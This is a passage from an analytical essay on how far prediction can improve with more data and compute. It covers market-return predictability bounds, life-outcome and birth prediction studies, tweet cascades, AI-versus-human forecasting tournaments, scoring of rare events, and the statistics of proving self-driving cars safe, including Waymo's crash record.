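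Chen and colleagues applied the formula to monthly US financial data, training on 1933–1989 and testing on 1990–2024. They used two sets of up to 20,000 random features. Features in one set level off when inputs are extreme, and features in the other keep growing. For each series, they tried to predict the part that its own previous value doesn't explain. These are some of their 95% lower bounds on the true R²:

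| What the model predicts | Bound, features that level off | Bound, features that keep growing | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market return | 9% | 19% | 2% |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 67% | 41% | 42% |
| Earnings relative to share prices | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Long-term bond yield | 27% | 15% | 1% |
| Inflation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The market figures imply that returns are roughly five to ten times as predictable as the best model's performance suggests. If so, much of what looks like irreducible error in finance is estimation error. This weakens the uncertainty claim, but compute alone is still unlikely to solve the problem, because the models have too few months of data to learn from and the market produces only 12 more each year. Traders have the same short record, which may be why they haven't erased the pattern.

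Better assumptions can still help. For the Treasury bill rate, an ordinary regression on the random features reached an R² of 5%, while a method that first searched for useful variables and combinations of them reached 10% with the same data. Extra compute can make such searches possible, but a wider search also finds more patterns that exist only by chance.

An R² of 19% would be extraordinarily valuable. By a formula that Chen and colleagues give, an investor who knew the true relationship could expect a Sharpe ratio of around 1.7 a year, about three times that of the market. That is a good reason to check how they arrived at the number:

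- The theorem assumes that the noise is equally strong in every month. If it was weaker in the training period than in the test period, pure noise could look predictable. Chen and colleagues rescale each series by its recent volatility to prevent this, and the bound held up in their simulations with changing volatility.
- They also cap every value at three standard deviations. This removes most of the heavy tail, so the bounds reveal little about whether anyone could predict a crash.
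- They report the highest bound across many model sizes. Picking the highest of many estimates tends to overstate the result.
- Across 14 series, the bounds from the features that level off have a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² achieved, which they offer as evidence that the method works. Most of that comes from one series, dividends relative to earnings. Without it, the correlation is about 0.3.

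A model's failure to beat the average doesn't prove that the market is unpredictable. The 19% figure is much less certain than this general argument.

### Predicting people's lives

Researchers have only one market history to study, but they can follow thousands of lives at once. The best-known test of predictions about lives is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which used data from a study of more than 4,000 US families. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams used information from a child's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15. The outcomes included school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

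The teams had thousands of variables, but their predictions were poor. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reports that even the winning model predicted little more than the average. The best entries were only modestly better than a linear regression on four variables an expert had chosen. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) argues that a contest with so many different teams probably reveals the current limit for a dataset, not just the limits of one method or group. Other data could have a higher limit.

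To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They highlighted "consequential intervening events", which happen between the last survey and the outcome. For example, a parent might die or a child might change schools at age 12. No survey at age nine could have recorded such events, so the uncertainty they create is irreducible at that age, but a survey at 14 would pick up many of them.

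Six outcomes are too few to judge how predictable lives are in general. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same study and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a regression on a single variable was 0.01.

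Some outcomes were much more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent, and 0.62 for the child's height. But even for height, a model that used only the child's sex and relative height at age nine did just as well as the complicated models. Scales that combined several answers were easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 instead of 0.02. Combining answers partly cancels their random errors, so some of the unpredictability comes from the questionnaire and not from people's lives.

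A shortage of compute probably wasn't the problem, since the entire run took only 959 hours of computing. The sample may have been too small. Cantrell and colleagues had more than 15,000 variables but at most about 1,700 families to train on at a time, so the models could easily have missed real patterns. The researchers also left out newer methods, such as language models.

### Four million people and one missing question

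A Dutch competition tested whether a far larger sample would help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey, and others used government registers that cover the whole population. The main score, F1, combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were right and, among people who had a child, the share it identified.

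| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People to learn from | 987 | About 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child that the best model identified | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its positive predictions that were right | 91% | 55% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 easier to reach, but the survey model also had smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Its main advantage was a question about whether and when people intended to have children. A model that used only the answer to this question reached an F1 of 0.64. The registers contained decades of records on income, education, housing and family for four thousand times as many people, but this didn't make up for the missing question.

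More data and larger models brought little improvement. The best register model hardly improved after about 100,000 people. A transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned large language model each scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of an ensemble of decision trees. For 21% of the people who had a child, all five top register models failed to predict it. But adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

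Births also allow an unusually direct estimate of the role of chance, because doctors know a lot about the odds of conceiving. A child born within three years has to be conceived in roughly the first 27 months. A couple with a 20% chance of conceiving each month will almost certainly succeed in that time, but a couple with a 5% chance will fail about a quarter of the time. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. They then trained a model with all the relevant facts and measured how well it predicted births.

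The resulting ceiling, shown in the table, suggests that biological chance accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the gap between the best survey model and a perfect score, and for less than a third of the corresponding gap in the registers. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many births result from failed contraception.

The real ceiling is probably lower, because the simulated people never change their minds, separate or put off having a child. But medical tests could raise the ceiling by identifying some of the couples who are less likely to conceive. Sivak and colleagues can therefore show that better information should improve the forecasts, but not by how much.

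Language models have done better on a different task, predicting the next event in a person's life. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on the lives of about 65,000 Germans, written out as lists of events such as finishing an apprenticeship or getting married. Given the first part of a life, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, was right in 15.0% of cases, and a transformer trained from scratch in 8.8%.

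The improvement came mostly from predicting timing. The language model named the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost. Many of these events are also easy to predict from earlier ones, such as the end of military service, which almost always follows its start. Still, the result is some evidence that pretraining on general text can give a model useful assumptions when the dataset is smaller. Pretraining may have made less difference in the Netherlands because a model could already learn the ordinary patterns from 4 million records.

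### How far will a tweet spread?

Social media offers much larger samples, and each outcome arrives within days. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets containing links to popular websites. They tried to predict the size of each tweet's cascade (its number of retweets) using only information available before the tweet went out.

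| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Content of the tweet and past success of the link | Below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | Almost 0.2 |
| Everything, including the user's past success | 0.42 |
| Everything, for the 183 million tweets with complete information | 0.48 |

The user's average number of past retweets alone gave predictions almost as accurate as all the information combined. Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the remaining variance is luck. But their measures of content were crude, such as a topic inferred from the words in a link's title. A current AI model could read a linked article, look at a picture and judge whether a joke was funny. The result is a good guide to what those measures could achieve in 2015, but it leaves open how much a better judge of content could add.

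To estimate the ceiling, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. A cascade starts with one user and spreads to each follower with a fixed probability. A tweet's quality is the average number of new people each sharer passes it on to. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of starting user and quality, 8 billion runs in all. Differences between runs with the same starting user and quality can only be due to luck.

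When every tweet had the same quality, a perfectly informed forecaster could reach an R² of about 0.93. When quality averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% from tweet to tweet, the highest possible R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the quality of each tweet exactly. Slightly better tweets occasionally produce enormous cascades, and their size depends heavily on luck.

The ceiling therefore depends on how much quality varies among real tweets, which nobody can observe directly. To infer quality from success, researchers would need to know how much of success is luck, which is what they set out to measure. Real sharing is also more complicated than the simulation, because people have limited attention and often follow the same accounts as their friends.

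Heavy tails make R² harder to interpret. Suppose a model forecasts 50,000 retweets for a tweet that gets 100,000. The squared error is as large as the total from being wrong by 50 on each of a million other tweets. A few huge cascades can therefore make R² low even if the model predicts ordinary tweets well. Predicting whether a tweet will get more than ten retweets is much easier, but an advertiser may care most about the rare tweets that spread widely.

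Martin and colleagues note that forecasting a cascade generally works much better once it has started than in advance. They call this approach "peeking", because early success already reflects some of the luck. For example, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) asked in *Can Cascades be Predicted?* whether a cascade that had reached a given size would double. An advertiser could use peeking to choose which of a hundred tweets to promote an hour after posting them, but not to write a popular tweet. Early observations could also improve forecasts of a financial panic or an epidemic, though there may be less time left to act.

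## Forecasting tournaments on future events

Language models are hard to test on past events because the outcome may be in their training data, or they may find it while searching the web. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to forecast as if it didn't have this information doesn't reliably work.

Even small leaks can affect the results of tests on questions that have already resolved. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, describes such a test of a system called AIA Forecaster. The system's average error was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for top human forecasters, but 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. If leaks also revealed the answers to 1.65% of the questions, they would account for more than half of the system's lead.

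Tournaments avoid this problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. People and AI systems submit probabilities, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known.

### Scoring a forecast

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning, the score is 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.64 if the candidate loses. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

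Suppose the best possible forecast from the available information is q. A forecaster who says p can then expect a score of:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is irreducible error and the second is avoidable error. If q is 80%, the irreducible error is 0.16, and a forecaster who says 60% adds 0.04 of avoidable error. Nobody can observe q, so we can't tell from a tournament how much of a score was avoidable. But when two forecasters answer the same questions, the first term is the same for both, so the difference in their scores estimates the difference in their avoidable error.

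Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, are usually the toughest human benchmark, and the general public is a much easier one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a tournament called ForecastBench. In 2025, it reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd within a year as AI systems overtook it. The superforecasters still did better than the best model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 (lower is better).

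### The prediction that AI will not pull ahead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They expect this because they think most of the error that trained people still make is irreducible.

They add that it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If events that a person calls 90% likely happen only 80% of the time, a simple correction would fix the problem. An AI system that beat people only by avoiding such mistakes would hardly have shown greater foresight.

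*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses their argument to dispute fears of an all-powerful superintelligence. Heylighen accepts that compute greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems or playing chess, but argues that most real decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other systems that are partly random and poorly observed. More reasoning then brings diminishing returns because reliable information is limited. Crime statistics, for instance, can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but nobody records the passing feelings and circumstances that lead a particular person to commit one.

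The crime example is a good reason to think a ceiling exists, but it doesn't show that people are near it. Heylighen also lists the weather, where AI models have improved on the best physics-based forecasts by many measures despite chaos. Politics may be harder to forecast because, as Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* points out, governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain.

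### ForecastBench and the market price

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and often concern one-off events.

In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and the others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early leaderboard with only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

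The institute describes these results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that AI systems keep improving but are still compared with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The AI systems and the humans also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

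On market questions, forecasters also see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* what a program would score by copying that price. The scores below use ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
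| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A program that copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (forecasts from 2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Three quarters of the leaderboard entries score no better than the copying program. In a stricter test of 527 entries, Dominus found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. Some anonymous entries were within half a percentage point of the market price on more than half of their questions, which suggests copying but doesn't prove it.

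The published index also makes it hard to see how fast AI has improved, because the institute's conversion from Brier scores changes as new questions come in. In April, the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Their index then fell by 4.7 points although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus's method converts the figures back to Brier scores. By that measure, the best AI system was about 0.002 worse than the market in April, and the leading system was 0.022 better by August. The superforecasters were 0.017 better than the market throughout.

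Luck may explain part of this lead. New AI systems enter every two weeks, and a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that one of them would eventually beat the human score by chance. The human score is also uncertain because it is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which bots and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions at the same time. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

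Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1 means about 1% less. The table combines results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which was published on 1 December.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
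|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots made no clear progress for the first four seasons and then nearly closed the gap in less than a year. The best individual people still have an edge. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

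Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. By November, the blogger Scott Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equalled or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. Judging by the Pros' results, "equalled" seems safer than "beat" when AI is compared with a team.

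### More computation or more information?

A forecasting system can improve because its model reasons better or because it has better information. The tournaments mostly test complete systems, so they rarely separate these two causes, but a few comparisons help distinguish them.

The clearest evidence on compute comes from bots that Metaculus runs itself, with the same prompt for every model. Metaculus entered two of these models in the spring tournament at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, using the same news service. Their scores are relative to Metaculus's other bots.

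| Model | Standard setting | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 (3.7 to 9.3) | 8.6 (5.1 to 12.1) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.2 (2.9 to 9.5) | 8.9 (6.4 to 11.5) |

Both models did better with more reasoning, but the intervals overlap so much that the gains could be luck. Newer models weren't reliably better either. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3, ahead of GPT-5.2, and the older o3 scored almost the same as GPT-5.2 at its higher setting.

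The effect of information is easier to see. ForecastBench's own models answered the same questions with and without the market price, and the price improved their median Brier score by about 0.13. That is about eight times the 0.016 by which the institute found language models improved in a year across all questions. The comparison is rough, because these models couldn't search for news and so had little other information. The price also reflects other people's reasoning, not just their information.

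Better search doesn't always help as much. In the spring tournament, eleven Metaculus bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, and the differences Metaculus found between them could be noise. Perhaps all the setups found the main news stories, or perhaps the model couldn't make good use of the extra details.

The leading systems use compute to gather information as well as to reason about it. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, discards outdated or irrelevant results, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. The winner of the spring Metaculus tournament ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts.

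This extra machinery now seems to matter more. A simple Metaculus bot using OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in early 2025, but none of the simple bots reached the top ten in spring 2026. After the previous tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* concluded that such design choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems, down from the nine months estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

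Averaging several systems' forecasts helps only if the systems are good. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros by itself, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Weak bots add errors that averaging doesn't cancel, and bots that share models and news sources tend to make the same mistakes.

Developers can also train models specifically for forecasting, using questions that have already resolved. Torchcast, whose three submissions topped the early ForecastBench leaderboard in July, combines commercial models with ones it trained. Another company, Lightning Rod, claims in *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* that its forecasting model runs on a single GPU and performs about as well as much larger models. If so, specialised training can make up for a much smaller model size, though both companies have an interest in saying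 so.

An organiser could isolate the effect of compute by giving models of several sizes the same documents and varying how long each one reasons. The models would also need the same training cutoff date, because a newer model's training data may include more recent facts.

### Events too rare to score

Most tournament questions are about fairly ordinary events and resolve within months. Accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on disasters. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many independent disasters a 1-in-1,000 chance. Even if the forecasts are exactly right, 1,000 questions could easily pass without a disaster. It would take about 3,000 questions without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. Distinguishing that rate from one twice as high takes around 8,000 questions, about 80 times as many as the Pros and bots shared in spring.

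The Brier score also hardly penalizes mistakes about such events. If a forecaster always says 0% when the true probability is 0.1%, the error raises the expected penalty by 0.001², or one millionth, per question. Over 10,000 questions, this adds up to 0.01, the same increase as for saying 60% instead of 50% on one toss of a fair coin. A system could therefore treat every rare disaster as impossible and still rank first on a leaderboard.

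A logarithmic score is harsher, with an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens. But a forecaster who gives an event a 1 in 10,000 chance when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 loses an average of only 0.14 points per question on Metaculus's scale. Scores on individual questions in the spring tournament varied by about 18 points around the average, so a difference of 0.14 would be too small to notice.

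In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to discuss threats to humanity. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Yet the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The groups' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions gives no basis for judging which extinction estimate is closer.

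Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting infrequent and surprising events, such as political revolutions. The recent tournament results neither support nor undermine that part of their view.

Organisers can test forecasts of moderately rare events by pooling questions. The institute planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, which ask forecasters for the level that a quantity has a given chance of exceeding. If a well-calibrated forecaster names a level with a 1% chance of being exceeded for each of 1,000 quantities, about ten quantities should exceed their levels. But quantities measured over the same few months aren't independent. One financial crisis could push dozens of them past their levels at once, and a calm year would make an overconfident forecaster look good.

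### How far below the ceiling are people?

People and AI systems face the same unpredictable world, but it doesn't follow that AI can't predict it much better than people do. As Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, limits to prediction don't imply that people are particularly close to them.

An average Brier score alone doesn't show how much of the forecasters' error is avoidable. Suppose superforecasters average 0.08. If 0.075 of that is irreducible, even a perfect system could barely improve on them. If only 0.03 is irreducible, more than half of their error is avoidable.

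*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) says that at the extremes, IQ hardly predicts forecasting ability. This might suggest that extra intelligence stops helping and that people are near the limit, but the paper interprets it as a sign that forecasting is a specific, partly learnable skill that a high IQ doesn't automatically provide. Even if intelligence beyond a certain point didn't help people, a machine might gain from reading thousands of documents or practising on far more questions than a person could.

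People may fall furthest short in how much practice they get. Sotala discusses research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters and chess masters perform well as experts, whereas stockbrokers and intelligence analysts don't. Weather forecasters get quick feedback, so the poor performance of brokers and analysts may reflect poor feedback as well as unpredictable events. AI systems also get slow feedback on new events, but they can study many more resolved questions than people can.

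The tournaments offer some direct evidence that people don't yet forecast as well as possible. Two forecasters who made the best possible use of the same information would give the same probabilities, but in spring 2026 the Pros and the bots often disagreed considerably. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, so their average scores were close. At least one team, and probably both, must have missed information or misjudged its importance on many questions. If combining the two teams' forecasts beat either team alone, that would be clearer evidence that both can improve.

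These results don't show how much forecasts could still improve. The differences between forecasters' scores could come from small mistakes in judging events that are mostly chance, in which case even a perfect forecaster would win only narrowly. Studies of births suggest that prediction error for some social outcomes will stay high unless someone collects new information, and the same may be true of elections.

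In the 2026 results, AI hasn't clearly beaten a team of trained people. This is equally compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and with rapid progress that happened to reach the human level this year. If AI's score against the Pros stayed near zero over the next few years while models improved greatly at other tasks, that would be good evidence for a ceiling close to human performance. A steadily growing lead would show that people had been making avoidable errors, but not whether AI avoided them through more compute or better information.

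## Self-driving cars in service

Misjudging a rare event is more serious in driving than in forecasting because it can kill somebody. Sceptics therefore often chose driving as their example of a task that no system could master by learning from data. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, now carries passengers in driverless cars in 15 US cities, so there is a long record against which to test their argument.

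### The long-tail argument

Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), an extract from a book by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, makes the argument with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers whose average is 100,000. Nearly all are small, but a thousand are around 100 trillion each. Someone who samples ten numbers gets an average of 100. The average rises to about 1,000 after a thousand samples and about 10,000 after a million. It stays there, and the sampler feels sure of the answer, until a 100 trillion turns up after a billion samples and raises the average to 100,000.

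Levesque asks the reader to treat each number as the deaths in one simulated year with a new technology. The technology is meant to replace something that kills 36,000 people a year, as US traffic did in 2012. A billion simulations would wrongly suggest that it saves lives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made related arguments about outliers, the situations that a car's training data don't cover. A car will keep meeting them however many miles developers record.

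The main difficulty in driving is a long tail of rare cases, rather than the heavy-tailed outcomes in Levesque's example. One crash rarely harms more than a few people, so no single crash can transform the average the way the 100 trillion does. This makes a fleet's average harm much easier to estimate than the average harm of wars. The main exception would be a fault that made thousands of cars fail on the same day, such as one caused by a bad software update.

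### The curse of rarity

By 2015, several companies had promised to mass-produce self-driving cars before 2020. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) attributes the delay largely to the rarity of safety-critical events. Most driving data contain almost no information about these events, and a learner may fail to use the little there is.

A fuller 2022 version by Liu and Feng gives the mathematics. Suppose one recorded moment in a million is safety-critical, and every moment pushes the model's parameters in some direction during training. The pushes from ordinary moments are random and cancel out on average, while the critical moments all push the same way. In a million moments, the critical one adds 1 unit of signal, but the ordinary ones add about 1,000 units of noise, the square root of a million. The signal equals the noise only after a trillion moments. Ignoring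 the ordinary moments removes their noise, and Liu and Feng prove that, under assumptions like these, it cuts the variance of the training signal at least a millionfold.

The assumptions are extreme, because ordinary driving teaches a model useful things, such as how pedestrians usually move. Picking out the critical moments is also difficult. The model needs near misses as well as crashes to learn which actions prevent a crash, and much of a recording that ends in a crash is uneventful.

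### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Safety is also hard to prove when deaths are rare. If a car's true death rate is r per mile, the probability of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a developer would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its car is at least that safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would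 be enough to show the same for injuries.

A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate has a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

Showing that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers can take much longer than showing that it is as safe. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and models from Volvo and Mobileye also gave estimates in the billions of miles. The paper argues that the normal distribution, which all three used, is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and it proposes a method for fleets that have had zero to ten fatal crashes.

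Another objection is that the calculation assumes nothing is known about the car before its first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the miles should be judged by how much they add to the earlier evidence. Suppose engineering tests justify 90% confidence that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and leave a 10% chance that something is badly wrong and the rate is three times the human one. After 100 million miles without a death, that 10% falls to about 0.5%. This approach needs far fewer miles, but it depends on the initial 90% being reasonable. The message also warns that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

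### Do driving models improve with scale?

Waymo's researchers have measured scaling curves for part of the driving task. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict, from the previous five seconds, how up to eight road users, including Waymo's own car, would move over the next 11 seconds. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters.

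Loss fell roughly as a power law as compute grew. For a given amount of compute C, the best number of parameters grew as C^(0.63 ± 0.08) and the best number of training examples as C^(0.44 ± 0.06). With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

At the same compute, the best driving model has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the driving model also trains on about 50 times as much data, and its ratio of data to parameters is about 2,500 times as high. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to learn the less common manoeuvres, and driving may require less stored knowledge than language.

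They also tested whether lower loss meant better driving. Each model drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time among recorded and simulated road users. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew. This is good evidence that scale improves driving in general, but it tells us little about rare crashes, because overcautious runs and collisions were counted as the same kind of failure.

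The dataset could contain little information about them either, because at the human rate there is one death every 92 million miles, about 16 times the distance the recordings cover. The loss curve also flattened in a way that suggested a floor. This could be irreducible error, because nobody can know exactly what a cyclist will do 11 seconds ahead. But Baniodeh and colleagues think the main causes were probably the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of each scene. If they are right, more data or better inputs would lower the floor.

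### Making rare cases common

Developers can raise the number of rare cases without waiting for them to happen, most cheaply by searching the recordings of a whole fleet. *Taming the Tail* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), an essay for businesses that use machine learning, describes how Tesla collected a huge set of odd stop signs to train its driver-assistance system. It recommends building an "edge case engine" that spots unusual inputs, finds similar examples, labels them and retrains the model. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a study of 30,000 hours of driving in which a larger share of rare scenarios improved performance significantly.

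Mining can also draw on the behavior of other drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues found that models trained only on the movements of surrounding road users could still predict how Waymo's car would move. Ten miles of observing other road users were worth two or three miles of demonstration by a safety driver, although Waymo's own vehicles made all these recordings.

Simulators can also make rare events happen more often. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in a million. Ten thousand ordinary simulated trips will probably contain no such event. If the simulator raises the rate to one trip in a hundred, the same 10,000 trips will contain about a hundred, and the developer can correct for the higher rate by counting each as a ten-thousandth of an event. If the self-driving car crashes in five of the hundred, its estimated crash rate from this cause is five per 100 million trips.

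*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses simulation to estimate the probability that a measure of safety, such as the time left before a collision, drops below a threshold. It estimates this instead of checking whether the car behaved correctly, because correct behaviour is hard to define. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry.

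The simulated people must also behave realistically when they do something unusual. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recordings often contain only typical behaviour. They modelled road users as people who reason imperfectly and used the model to estimate the probability of rare behaviour and to generate new traffic situations.

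Liu and Feng point out that the standard technique for overrepresenting rare events becomes unreliable as the number of variables grows, so most tests cover short scenes with few road users. A small error in modelling one-in-a-million behaviour can also make the estimated danger far too high or too low. A simulator can endlessly vary the speed and distance of another car cutting in, but it will produce a police roadblock only if its designers included one or it learned from recordings of them.

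### Waymo's record

A Waymo safety paper published in 2024 covered 7.1 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The table compares crashes over that distance with the number expected from average human drivers. The counts and intervals are calculated from Waymo's published figures.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
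|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touched a moving Waymo car, whoever was at fault. For the last row, it assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

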